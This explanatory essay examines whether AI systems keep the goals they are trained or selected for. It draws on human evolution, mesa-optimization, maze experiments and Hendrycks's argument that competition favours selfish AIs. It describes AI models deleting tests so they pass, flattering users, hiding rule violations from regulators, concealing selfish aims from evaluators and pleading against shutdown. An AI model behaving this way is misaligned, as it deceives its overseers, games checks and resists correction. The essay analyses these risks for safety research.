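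Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI plans to keep the rejected model's base and train it further with reinforcement learning for later GPT-6 models. If that means keeping the parameters, later models could inherit faults that the tests missed. And if OpenAI rewards the model for passing the tests it failed, a later pass on those tests will be weaker evidence than a pass in September would have been.

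## Does human evolution show that AIs will not adopt the goals they are selected for?

Natural selection favoured people who passed on more of their genes, yet people use contraception and some choose to have no children. Many writers on AI safety take this as a warning that an AI trained for one goal may end up with a different one.

Natural selection favors inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an individual passes on through its own offspring and the extra offspring it helps its relatives raise. A man who cared only about this would spend his life donating to sperm banks, but hardly any men do this.

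*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* summarizes the argument that an AI will not adopt its developer's goals by default. The argument is that humans are the only known case in which selection produced general intelligence, and they did not end up with the objective it selected for.

### A search that produces another search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues were the first to state the argument technically, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible actions, plans or designs for those that score well by a standard represented inside the system. The person who designed a bottle cap is an optimizer, but the cap is not, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything.

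Gradient descent is an optimizer too, because it searches through parameter values. It may sometimes produce a network that is itself an optimizer, for instance one that compares several plans and picks the one it predicts will work best. Hubinger and colleagues call gradient descent the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer. Programmers write the standard that gradient descent uses, but not the one the network uses, which training selects because it scores well on the training tasks.

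Suppose a network earns a reward whenever it reaches a door in a maze, and all the doors in training are red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward. If someone later puts the network in a maze with blue doors and some red furniture, it may navigate skilfully to the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues call a network like this pseudo-aligned, meaning that its goal agrees with the reward on the training data but not in every new situation.

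They use evolution to illustrate the idea. Plants mostly follow fixed responses that natural selection has tuned, whereas humans make plans and judge them by their own standards, which hardly include the frequency of their genes. In a footnote, they call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but warn that it won't stand up to intense scrutiny. They therefore argue separately about when training would produce an optimizer.

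One of these arguments uses the bits from the previous section. Say a network has to cope with N situations that each need different behaviour, and training can supply P bits of selection in total. Bits that go into tuning fixed responses have to be divided among the N situations. Bits that go into a general ability to search pay off everywhere, because the network can use the whole ability in each situation. If it costs f(x) bits of training to build a search worth x bits, the best amount of search is

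x* = arg max [(P − f(x))/N + x]

For example, let P be 10,000 and let f(x) be x², a cost invented for the illustration.

| Number of situations | Best amount of search (bits) | Total per situation (bits) | Total without any search (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

Training should devote almost nothing to building search if there are ten situations, but everything it can if there are a thousand. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. If it is roughly right, training one AI for every kind of office work is more likely to produce a network that plans towards its own goals than training a separate narrow system for each task.

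### Squirrels and taste buds

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the best-known current version of the argument in "You Don't Get What You Train For", Chapter 4 of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expand on it in an online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*.

Their example is a squirrel that hides nuts. It probably doesn't know that winter is coming. Squirrels with a slight urge to hide nuts survived more winters, so the urge spread. A squirrel that understood winter, food and mating could in principle hide nuts as part of a plan to pass on its genes, and it might choose better hiding places. But squirrels had to survive the winter long before any could have evolved a brain capable of such a plan, and an urge could evolve much more easily.

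Urges like this can be crude. In the few studies that Yudkowsky and Soares mention, squirrels left more than 70% of the nuts they hid unrecovered. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but they ignored leaks that researchers had made visible but silent.

Human tastes have a similar history. It was easier for genes to link sweetness to pleasure than to build in a concept of nutrition, and the link worked well as long as sweet things were mostly fruit. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares describes how a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them hardly mattered until technology made it large, with inventions like Oreos and Doritos.

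Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to produce drives of this kind in AIs, because it strengthens whatever most easily improves the score. They think this has already happened with flattery. Human raters reward the answers they like, and they can give the same ratings to an AI that helps the user and one that gets the user to say it helped. An AI that has learned to flatter can harm a user at risk of psychosis. Even an AI with coherent long-term plans instead of crude urges could learn either goal from the same ratings.

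### What a single case can prove

Human evolution supports the weak claim that selection for one thing can produce a mind that wants other things. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares hopes that this is uncontroversial. He separates it from the stronger claim that if an AI valued goodness only in the way that humans value genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. To forecast that AIs will not adopt the goals they are selected for, we would also need a reason to think that such a mismatch is likely.

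Human evolution is a single case, so it is weak evidence that AIs will not adopt the goals they are selected for. Suppose someone starts out thinking that every rate of mismatch between selected and adopted goals, from never to always, is equally plausible. The expected rate is then 50%. By Laplace's rule of succession, one observed mismatch raises it to 67%, and one observed match would have lowered it to 33%. Even this small shift depends on assuming that evolution and AI training are examples of the same kind of process.

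How badly humans have done by evolution's standard is also debatable. *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* argues that they may be doing astonishingly well, partly because humanity might spread through the universe, which very few things could ever do. A commenter replied that the warning about AI still stands, because people don't robustly aim at fitness and their aims can diverge from it when their surroundings change. The commenter seems right, since a species can succeed for a long time by pursuing things that are only correlated with fitness.

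*The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, raises another doubt. The optimist thinks aliens could have predicted from studying early humans that their civilised descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun. If so, an observer who looked only at fitness would have gone wrong, but one who looked at what human brains find rewarding could have done fairly well. The pessimist agrees that sane aliens could have predicted this, but thinks people are not in a position to do the same for AIs.

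### Which part of AI development resembles evolution?

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing evolution to different parts of AI development. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to gradient descent, as do Yudkowsky and Soares. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, compares it to the engineers who write the learning algorithm (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's). Kokotajlo's table is close to Byrnes's version, since it compares evolution to the developer's redesigns and learning within a lifetime to training.

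| In animals | If evolution is like training | If evolution is like design |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers revising the training set-up |
| Genome | The network's parameters | The code for training and running the network |
| Learning within a lifetime | Whatever the finished network works out in use | Training |
| Adult behaviour | The finished network's behaviour | The finished network's behaviour |

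The software-repair model from the beginning of the report, which deleted tests to make them stop failing, can show how the predictions differ. If evolution is like training, reward corresponds to fitness, and the network acquires whichever drives were correlated with reward. It might learn an urge to make error messages disappear. Like the human taste for sugar, this urge could outlast the conditions that produced it, so the model might also hide errors in a customer's accounts, where nobody rewards it.

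If evolution is like design, the reward function corresponds to an animal's innate rewards. The model's goal becomes whatever led to reward in its own training, much as the rat learned to want the restaurant's bins. Its goal would be for the tests to pass, no matter how. The problem would then be mainly the developer's reward function, and the next model should learn a better goal if the developer improves it.

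Hubinger and colleagues define the inner alignment problem as the gap between the reward and the goal that the network learns, and the outer alignment problem as the gap between the developer's intentions and the reward. The contraception argument is about inner alignment if evolution corresponds to training. It is mostly about outer alignment if evolution corresponds to design, because evolution selected for fitness but gave people brains that reward sugar and sex.

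Under the design matching, evidence about inner alignment has to come from human lifetimes. People generally come to want things that their brains reward, such as food and company, although few want the reward signal itself. We should then expect an AI's goals to stay fairly close to what its training rewarded, though the details could still be surprising. Someone who had carefully chosen every innate human drive would be unlikely to have foreseen astrology, or people taking a drug because they dislike their own appetite. Byrnes himself expects very difficult inner alignment problems under either matching.

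The amount of information involved suggests that training is more like learning than like evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which has about 3 billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes at two bits each, and much of it is repetitive. The brain then has to grow from those instructions. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly, and experience likewise changes a brain's connections without going through the genes. The previous section's figures also fit this comparison, since choosing between models supplies a handful of bits and a training run supplies millions.

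Yudkowsky and Soares accept this difference, but *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* argues that it makes good AI goals less likely. Our ancestors did better if they seemed friendly and honest. A few genes could never encode a complete guide to lying, so making people real friends was a simple way to make them seem like good friends. Gradient descent can instill an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly talk without any friendship behind it, just as an AI can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

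*Human Values Are Contingent* adds that human ideals depended on the details of primate history. It traces friendship to the need for allies in a tribe, and argues that even curiosity was not inevitable in its human form. The experiments with evolved rewards suggest that something like curiosity may be less accidental than friendship, because simulated learners with little time did far better when novelty was rewarding.

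The point about imitation is a good one, since a friendly conversation is weak evidence of friendly goals. But a network that can hold many patterns of false friendliness can also hold an accurate concept of honesty, which natural selection could not encode in a genome. Although training is not guaranteed to connect this concept to what the AI wants, the concept is available to connect, and the squirrel's ancestors had nothing comparable.

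### Learning that dies with the learner

People who make the contraception argument often also forecast a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's capabilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. Human abilities grew rapidly once people had culture, while human genes changed very little. If training is like evolution, something similar might happen inside an AI.

Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the leap in human capabilities had a cause that AI development lacks. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. Only genes carry information to the next generation, and selection changes them slightly. Pope conservatively assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or more than 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. When people began to teach their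 children, some of that learning survived. Even if culture preserved only 1/10,000 of it, knowledge would have accumulated about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change.

So a huge amount of learning was going to waste until culture preserved it. AI developers put most of their computing power into training the model that they will use, so they have no comparable waste to prevent. Researchers have tried nesting one learning process inside another. Pope cites a method that put 10 to 40 times as much computation into the inner process as the outer one, compared with a billion times as much in evolution. Later research got about the same performance with almost none of the inner computation.

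Developers already pass on what their models learn, by reusing parameters and by training new models on text that older ones wrote. This supports Pope's view that a line of AI models is not like a line of animals without culture. He thinks AI could advance very fast if AIs take over AI research or seek out their own training data, but he expects a less abrupt change that developers can study as it happens.

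Pope's separate objection about goals is that early and modern people are like two training runs with different data. A person born today starts with a fresh brain and learns from today's surroundings, so it isn't surprising that modern people behave differently from early ones. The contraception argument instead treats early people as a system in training and modern people as the same system after release.

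This is a strong objection to using evolution as evidence about what a finished AI will do after release. It is a weaker objection to using evolution as evidence about changes between models. A developer that keeps its old reward function and trains a new model on new tasks is doing roughly what Pope describes. Human history suggests that old rewards can have unwelcome effects in new surroundings, as when the innate reward for sweetness stayed much the same while the food supply changed greatly.

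Pope expects methods for aligning AIs to keep working after most redesigns. He lists eight methods, including training on human feedback, and eleven technical advances, such as better ways to balance a model's size against the amount of training data. He doesn't expect any of the advances to badly disrupt any of the methods. This is a prediction, and he didn't test all 88 pairs of methods and advances. The experiment with automated researchers in the previous section slightly supports it, because the agents' methods also worked on larger models.

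### Would anyone build an AI by an evolution-like search?

Byrnes's main objection is about engineering. He says that the comparison between evolution and training assumes three things about the first AGI:

- People write an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, that searches automatically for an inner one.
- The outer algorithm does most of the real design work, so that people look at the inner algorithm and can't tell how it works.
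- The inner algorithm is the AGI by itself and can work out new ideas without the outer one, just as a person can answer a hard question without waiting for several generations of descendants.

He thought it unlikely that all three would hold. Engineers who wanted to build machines with flapping wings studied how animals fly, rather than breeding thousands of random machines and keeping the ones that stayed in the air longest. People also invented every well-known learning algorithm themselves. Automated search is most useful for algorithms that need little computation to run but are too complicated for a person to write, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, run for weeks on expensive hardware but rest on a few simple principles.

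Byrnes expected AGI to learn continually, as people do. A person has to keep storing new information to follow a conversation or solve a hard problem. In his view, the learning algorithm would keep running for as long as the AI was in use, so nobody could separate the inner algorithm from the outer one.

The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* replies that gradient descent is already doing the detailed engineering, while researchers mostly improve general methods and add computing power. This is largely true of language models. People design the architecture and the learning algorithm, as Byrnes predicted, but they still understand only a little of what the finished parameters do. Most models also keep their parameters fixed after release, and they are far more capable than those of 2021. Byrnes had doubted that the kind of learning used in GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would be enough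 for AGI.

So his forecast about how people would build advanced AI looks weaker than it did, at least for now. But his comparison of the genome to code doesn't depend on that forecast. A language model's parameters still come from long training on a lot of data, and its code is still short and written mostly by people.

### Dogs, hens and cannibal insects

Selective breeding may be a closer comparison for training than natural selection, because somebody chooses what to reward. A dog breeder decides which behaviour to select for and what surroundings the dogs grow up in, much as an AI developer picks the text, the tasks and the reward. Like humans, dogs did not evolve to care about their genetic fitness, but breeders were not trying to make them care about it. They wanted loyal, friendly animals, and they mostly succeeded in breeding them.

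The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* expects that dogs bred for intelligence as well as loyalty would stay roughly loyal even as they became cleverer than people. The pessimist replies with cases where selection produced unwanted behaviour. When researchers selected insects for small populations, the insects ate each other's larvae rather than laying fewer eggs, as one might have expected. And when breeders picked the hens that laid the most eggs in each coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive.

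Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each hen in a cage of four calm hens lays five eggs a week, so the cage produces 20. If one hen is a bully, she lays six, but her three neighbours drop to three each, and the cage produces 15. Breeders who want more eggs will pick the bully if they compare individual hens, but the calm hens if they compare whole cages. Similarly, a company that rewards each of its coding agents for finishing its own tasks could end up with agents that break each other's work.

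The optimist takes these failures as a reason to think carefully about what to select for, and argues that AI developers have better tools than breeders. Selective breeding can only work with traits that already exist in the animals, so nobody could breed a dog that speaks perfect English. Evolution also gives very sparse feedback, since selection depends on how many offspring an animal leaves and doesn't identify which of its desires were good. A language model learns from billions of examples of what to write next, so it has fewer ways to do well by accident.

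The comparison with breeding is probably the better guide to what a developer can control, but it is less reassuring about behaviour the developer can't observe. A breeder sees whether a dog bites. But a dog that behaved well only in front of breeders would pass every round of selection, and the same breeders would not discover the problem by testing its descendants. A dog is unlikely to behave this way, but a capable AI might.

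### Was fitness ever the target?

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* rejects the usual wording of the contraception argument, which says that evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness. The paper calls this a technically incorrect shorthand, because fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait in a particular environment. Selection instead favoured many traits, which in early humans included a liking for sweet food, an interest in sex, and attachment to their children.

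When a dairy farmer breeds from the cows that give more milk, people say he is selecting for milk, not fitness, even though those cows have more calves. Nor do they expect the cows to care about the frequency of their genes. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* suggests describing natural selection in the same way. On that description, humans were selected to mate, hunt, make allies and avoid disease, and they still want most of these things today.

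On this account, human goals have carried over to modern life rather well. In its alternative title, *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* claims that evolution suggests "robust rather than fragile generalization". Early humans also could not want fitness as such, because nobody had the concept. A language model, by contrast, is trained on many thousands of mentions of honesty before anyone rewards it for being honest.

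Soares's junk food example answers part of this well. The liking for sweetness did carry over, but it now leads people to eat food that harms their health. Developers usually care about the purpose behind a reward, so an AI that keeps pursuing the proxy doesn't help them much. A company that rewards convincing reports might get an AI that goes on writing convincing reports in every new situation, whether or not they are true.

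The two views therefore lead to different expectations for different goals. If training rewards a goal directly and in many settings, as it could with refusing to help build a bomb, human evolution gives some reason to expect that the AI will keep it. Honesty about something that no rater can check is more like fitness or health, because training can reward only things that usually accompany it.

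### What trained networks have shown

Experiments on AI can test the weak claim without relying on biology. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues published the maze experiment that Kokotajlo describes, in which a network kept going to the usual corner after the cheese had moved. The network could still find its way through unfamiliar mazes, but it used that skill to get to the wrong place. The experiment closely resembles the thought experiment with red doors from three years earlier.

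Another of their games resembles the history of sugar. The network earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training, keys were scarce and chests were plentiful, so it was always worth picking up a key. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the network kept collecting keys it couldn't use.

These results show that a trained network can pursue a proxy goal. They are little evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers built games in which the proxy and the real goal earned the same reward. If the cheese had moved around during training, a network that always ran to the corner would have scored badly, and gradient descent would have tended to change it. Developers can add training tasks that reward only the real goal when they know that a proxy earns the same reward. But a large model trains on so many kinds of task that nobody can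 list all the proxies that do.

Some networks have also learned just what their trainers hoped. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* cites researchers who trained a network on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. They examined its internal workings and confirmed that it had learned a general method for adding such numbers. The pessimist accepts that training can shape behaviour here, but objects that each success depends on the particular data, test and search method, and that simple arithmetic is little evidence of what a powerful AI would want.

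Image classifiers are a less tidy example. Tiny changes to a picture can make an ordinary classifier give a nonsensical answer, even though the picture looks fine to a person. After researchers trained classifiers on such pictures, the changes needed to fool them also affected what people saw. Training against a known weakness had apparently made the classifiers' perception more like ours.

Newer experiments with language models suggest that the reward only partly determines an AI's goals. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, stories about well-behaved AIs still affected a model's choices after all the models had gone through the same post-training. Natural selection has no equivalent of this, because the squirrel's ancestors could not learn from written stories. The nearest human parallel is upbringing, which again makes training seem more like a single lifetime than like evolution.

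## Does competition between AIs favour selfish ones?

The contraception argument is about what a single AI will want after training. When many AIs are in use, people copy some of them and abandon others, which can also affect what AIs in general want. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that this process will favour selfish AIs, even if some developers succeed in building unselfish ones. Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and his argument has three premises and a conclusion:

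1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition between companies and between countries weakens people's deliberate control over which AIs spread.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
4. So the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

### Weak and strong constraints

The first premise is easy to accept. Armies, companies and private users want different things from an AI, so there will be many kinds. New AIs will resemble old ones because developers reuse parameters, data and designs, and some AIs will spread further than others. These conditions are enough for some kind of selection, but selection changes goals only if AIs with certain goals have more successors and those successors share the goals. That is harder to establish.

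To support the second premise, Hendrycks describes how a company might gradually hand control to an AI. At first the AI writes adverts from detailed instructions, and staff check everything. After a year without mistakes, the checks look like a waste of money, so the company drops them and asks for whole campaigns. Later it gives the AI a bank account and the power to hire people. Competitors that refuse to do the same have higher costs and lose business.

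He thinks the history of AI shows a similar trade. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Developers have since moved to deep learning, which performs better but is much harder to understand. So they are willing to give up some understanding for performance, though it doesn't follow that they would accept an AI that works against them.

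His clearest example is about the limits companies put on their AIs. One company tells its AI never to break the law. Another tells its AI not to get caught, or to risk getting caught when the profit is larger than the fine. The second AI has all the first one's options and some extra ones, so it will generally earn more.

Suppose that ten times a year, an AI could gain £100,000 for its company by breaking a rule. The regulator notices 5% of violations and fines the company £1 million for each. The expected fine is £50,000 per violation, so an AI that breaks the rule whenever doing so is profitable earns its company, on average, £500,000 a year more than a law-abiding rival. If the fine rises to £3 million, the expected fine is £150,000, and both AIs obey the rule. But if an AI can hide its violations well enough that the regulator notices only 1% of them, the expected fine falls to £30,000,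 and breaking the rule is profitable again. Higher fines can therefore make obeying the rule more profitable than breaking it, but they also increase the reward for hiding violations.

### A wide definition of selfishness

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent spread its own information, often at the expense of others. An animal's information is its genes, while an AI's could be parameters, code or a design that other developers copy. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because the mother will then mate again sooner. The lion does this without knowing about genes, and an AI's behaviour can likewise be selfish without the AI wanting to spread its information.

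The definition is broad. His examples include an AI that makes people reluctant to turn it off by pleading with them, and an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person without a job. By this standard, a washing machine that put laundries out of business was also selfish. This breadth makes the third premise easier to accept but the conclusion less alarming, since some "selfish" AIs would just be popular products.

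The more worrying traits are those that help an AI spread in ways its users wouldn't choose. Hendrycks expects AIs to spread if they are useful, but also if they only seem useful, if they gain resources, or if they are hard to switch off. If a company has two AIs and one runs its payroll, stock control and email, the company will probably abandon the other first.

He also warns against equating selfishness with self-preservation or power-seeking. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder helps its relatives survive, so in his terms it spreads its own information. Likewise, an AI might spread its information best by giving resources to similar AIs. The theory therefore predicts less about how an AI will behave than the word "selfish" suggests.

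### Why kinship and reciprocity might not protect people

Natural selection also produces cooperation, so Hendrycks considers whether the same mechanisms would make AIs considerate towards people. One is kin selection, which biologists describe with Hamilton's rule:

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is how closely the two are related. Full siblings have an r of one half, so a gene for helping a sibling can spread if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. AIs and people share almost none of the relevant information, so r is close to zero and no realistic benefit to people is large enough for a tendency to help them to spread this way. Two copies of the same AI have an r of about one, so kin selection would tend to make AIs help each other rather than us. Hendrycks points out that we are much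 more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

Through reciprocity, an agent can gain by helping someone unrelated who later returns the favour. Suppose an AI gives up 1 unit to help a person, and half the time the person returns a favour worth 3. The average return is 1.5, so helping is worthwhile. Once the AI can do nearly everything better itself, the same favour may be worth only 0.5, and the AI loses by helping even if the person always returns it. Hendrycks compares this to how people rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to offer.

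Groups that cooperate can also outcompete groups that do not. But a group of AIs and people would have this advantage over a group of AIs alone only if the people contributed something. Chimpanzees often help members of their own troop but can be vicious to other troops.

Two unrelated kinds of organism can also come to share interests by merging. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes a proposal by the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg that humans and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual". Their precedent is the ancient fusion of two microbes that led to complex cells. One of the microbes became the mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy and mostly leave descendants only when the cell does. The proposal is speculative, and humans do not currently depend on AI to reproduce.

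Domestication can also make an animal helpful to another species. A guide dog is not related to its owner, but breeders choose which dogs have puppies, so a dog that helps people can leave more descendants than one that doesn't.

### How Darwinian is AI development?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply in *Philosophical Studies*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions cover selective breeding as well as selection in the wild. The generalisation that selection makes creatures selfish comes mostly from the wild, where nobody chooses which creatures reproduce.

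They rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. In a 2009 book he compared populations on several dimensions, including how faithfully parents pass on their traits and how much success depends on an individual's own traits rather than on luck. Another is whether small changes usually have small effects on fitness. If they do, a population can improve gradually. He also considered whether some parts of the organism specialise in reproduction, as eggs and sperm do.

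Wild animals are typical Darwinian populations. Empires are a marginal case because they can grow at each other's expense but have no clear offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal, because they multiply without mutating.

Boudry and Friederich add dimensions on which AI development differs noticeably from evolution in the wild.

| Dimension | Wild animals | AI development |
|---|---|---|
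| Where new variants come from | Random mutation and mixing of genes | Mostly engineers who expect a change to help |
| Size of the changes | Usually small | Often large, such as a new architecture |
| Source of inherited traits | Almost entirely parents | Also competitors, published methods and unrelated models |
| What determines which variants have successors | Survival and mating | Developers and customers, who can plan ahead |

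They consider the last row the most important, which seems right. Breeders can produce gentle dogs from random mutations as long as they choose the gentle ones. Engineers who understood every change they made could still produce a dangerous AI if their customers wanted one.

Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when lineages borrow heavily from each other. But borrowing can also spread a trait faster. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* gives the example of bacteria, which can copy genes for antibiotic resistance from very different lineages without the right mutation having to arise in their own. An AI might similarly work out what it needs to survive and find code that provides it.

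The example comes from a discussion of a 2026 paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. The paper is about evolvable AI, whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that such systems could inherit what earlier ones had learned and improve by design, and that Steels finds their potential speed "deeply alarming". So directed changes and borrowing make AI development less like natural selection without making it slower or safer.

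People could also lose control of the changes while keeping control of selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) describes a case where people decide which AIs get computing power, but the AIs determine how their successors differ from them. In Price's equation, people would control the selection term and AIs the transmission term. The transmission term can be larger than the selection term, as in the earlier example of two lines of models.

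### Dogs, cats and fighting dogs

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. Domestic animals that escape and breed without human control are called feral.

The domestication of dogs meets Lewontin's conditions, but its results can be very different from those of evolution in the wild. Boudry and Friederich point out that people often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding, and that many breeds have become meek and obedient as a result.

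AI systems are in a similar position, at least for now. GPT-5 exists because GPT-4's developer decided to build it, not because GPT-4 copied itself and competed in the wild. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to try to remove AIs that show signs of selfishness or deceit, which would put such AIs at a disadvantage. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the same side, arguing that selection for usefulness makes AIs submissive and sycophantic, the opposite of selfish. Hendrycks, on the other side, also expects AIs that tell people what they want to hear.

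Domesticated AIs aren't necessarily safe, because breeders may want dangerous traits. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could choose the AIs that are best at killing. These AIs would still be domesticated, since people would control which ones had successors.

Hendrycks had anticipated the comparison with breeding and rejected it in an appendix. He argues that competition determines most of what people select, so their choices don't reflect what they would ideally want. If a company picks the most competitive AI to avoid bankruptcy, he sees little point in calling this artificial rather than natural selection. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development is already natural selection.

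Competition between breeders differs from competition between animals that control their own reproduction. Fierce competition between racehorse breeders has made horses faster and sometimes harmed their health, but it has not produced horses that escape to breed. Competitive pressure can make breeders neglect things they care about, but the animals still have to suit the breeders.

### Aircraft and nuclear reactors

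Competition has not always made dangerous technology less safe. Boudry and Friederich discuss aviation, which has become much safer while airlines competed for passengers. An airline that neglects safety can lose its reputation or even go out of business. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, investigators found serious security failures, and legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

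Their other example is nuclear power, which became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting deaths from accidents. Critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety, but some analysts now think nuclear safety rules are too strict.

These examples show that safety can improve under competition, but not that competition caused the improvement. Boudry and Friederich themselves attribute it to regulation, liability laws and demand for safety. Nuclear power may be a better example of governments limiting competition than of the market rewarding safety.

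Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI could be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors. A reactor has a limited number of well-understood ways to fail, such as losing its coolant, whereas a general-purpose AI could cause harm in many ways. Engineers also understand reactors far better than they understand large neural networks.

They reply that for centuries breeders selected for the traits they wanted without knowing about DNA, though breeding sometimes went wrong, as when some potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. So selection can be deliberate even when nobody understands the mechanism. The comparison is weaker for faults that take longer to notice than poisoning.

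### Do many buyers act like one breeder?

Airline passengers risk their own lives on the airline they choose. Crashes are widely reported, and investigators can usually find the cause. An AI that secretly breaks the law for its owner, by contrast, may harm people who had no part in choosing it, and people may never trace the harm back to the AI.

Suppose 1,000 companies each choose between a careful AI and a careless one. The careless AI earns its company an extra £10,000 but causes £50,000 of damage, spread evenly over all 1,000 companies. Each company bears only £50 of the damage its own AI does, so it gains £9,950 by choosing the careless one. If every company does so, each gains £10,000 and loses £50,000. A single owner of all the companies would choose the careful AI.

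Buyers act much like breeders when they notice a trait and it affects them. They will probably reject an AI that disobeys them or ruins their work. They have much less reason to reject one that harms strangers or slightly increases a risk that everyone shares, unless the law makes them pay for it.

Buyers may also keep an AI they would no longer choose. A company might put up with serious faults in the AI that runs its payroll if replacing it would take six months. This selects for AIs that are hard to remove, even though no customer asked for that trait. It probably supports Hendrycks's argument better than the example of the lost job does.

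The two sides also mean different things by "selfish". The careless AI fits Hendrycks's definition because it spreads at other people's expense. Boudry and Friederich would call a self-aware AI selfish if it aimed to survive, and perhaps to reproduce, regardless of what its designers wanted. An AI that cuts corners for its owner doesn't need such goals and may be perfectly obedient. Market competition is a good reason to expect AIs that harm outsiders, but a much weaker reason to expect AIs that want to survive.

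### An AI that knows what people select for

Unlike a dog, a capable AI may know what its developers are testing for and hide its faults. Hendrycks therefore doubts that people can reliably select against selfishness in AIs that understand their situation and can adapt their behaviour.

Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI could hide its motives, but they say that using this to support Hendrycks's conclusion may make the argument circular. An AI hides selfish aims only if it already has them, so its deception can't explain how selection made it selfish. They add that a Darwinian explanation would need AIs to become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers responding effectively.

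The charge of circularity works against arguments that treat deception as the origin of selfish aims. But an explanation based on natural selection doesn't have to include where new variants come from. Mutation supplies them in animals, and training could supply them in AI. Kokotajlo's list of possible goals includes resources and power, which a model might come to pursue because they were useful for earning reward. If some models acquire such an aim and hide it, tests will remove only the models that show it. Selection would then explain why an aim that came from training persisted.

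A better objection is that selection takes many generations. Suppose 1% of models secretly have a selfish aim, leave 10% more successors than other models, and pass the aim on to every successor. The selfish models will outnumber the rest after about 48 generations. If people release a new generation every six months, this takes 24 years, which leaves a lot of time for someone to notice. If AIs copied themselves every hour, it would take two days.

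Hendrycks argues that millions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. This seems plausible only if AIs design and release their successors without waiting for people. While people control the releases, any gradual increase in selfishness would be slow. Selfishness could still increase suddenly, because only a few leading models exist at any time and one with a hidden aim could become the most popular by chance. Boudry and Friederich would not call that natural selection, but they admit that the distinction would be little comfort after a catastrophe.

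*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a related problem, in which people evaluate AIs and restrict the replication of those they judge to be self-directed. If the evaluators never make mistakes, strong enough control gives aligned AIs the advantage, even when alignment would otherwise put them at a disadvantage. In practice, an AI might only appear aligned, or replicate through channels that people don't control.

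Suppose, using invented numbers, that the number of aligned AIs grows by 10% a month and the number of self-directed ones by 20%. If people block six in ten new self-directed copies, the self-directed AIs grow by only 8%, and their share shrinks. But if half of those copies fool the evaluators, people block only three in ten, and the self-directed AIs grow by 14%. The policy then fails, even though people can still block any copy they recognise as self-directed.

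### Evolution without a reward

Boudry and Friederich agree with the other side that AIs could undergo ordinary natural selection if they competed for resources and copied themselves without human control, with some variation between copies. Such AIs might then come to seek dominance and resist people who tried to switch them off.

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of selection with very simple agents on a grid. Populations reached more than 60,000 agents, and the grids measured up to 1,024 squares on each side. Each agent had its own small neural network, with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 parameters and no memory.

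The agents needed water and energy to stay alive, and a material called biomass to make offspring. An agent that collected enough could copy itself, with small random changes to the copy's parameters. The agents received no reward and learned nothing during their lives. Their behaviour changed over generations only because some agents had more offspring than others.

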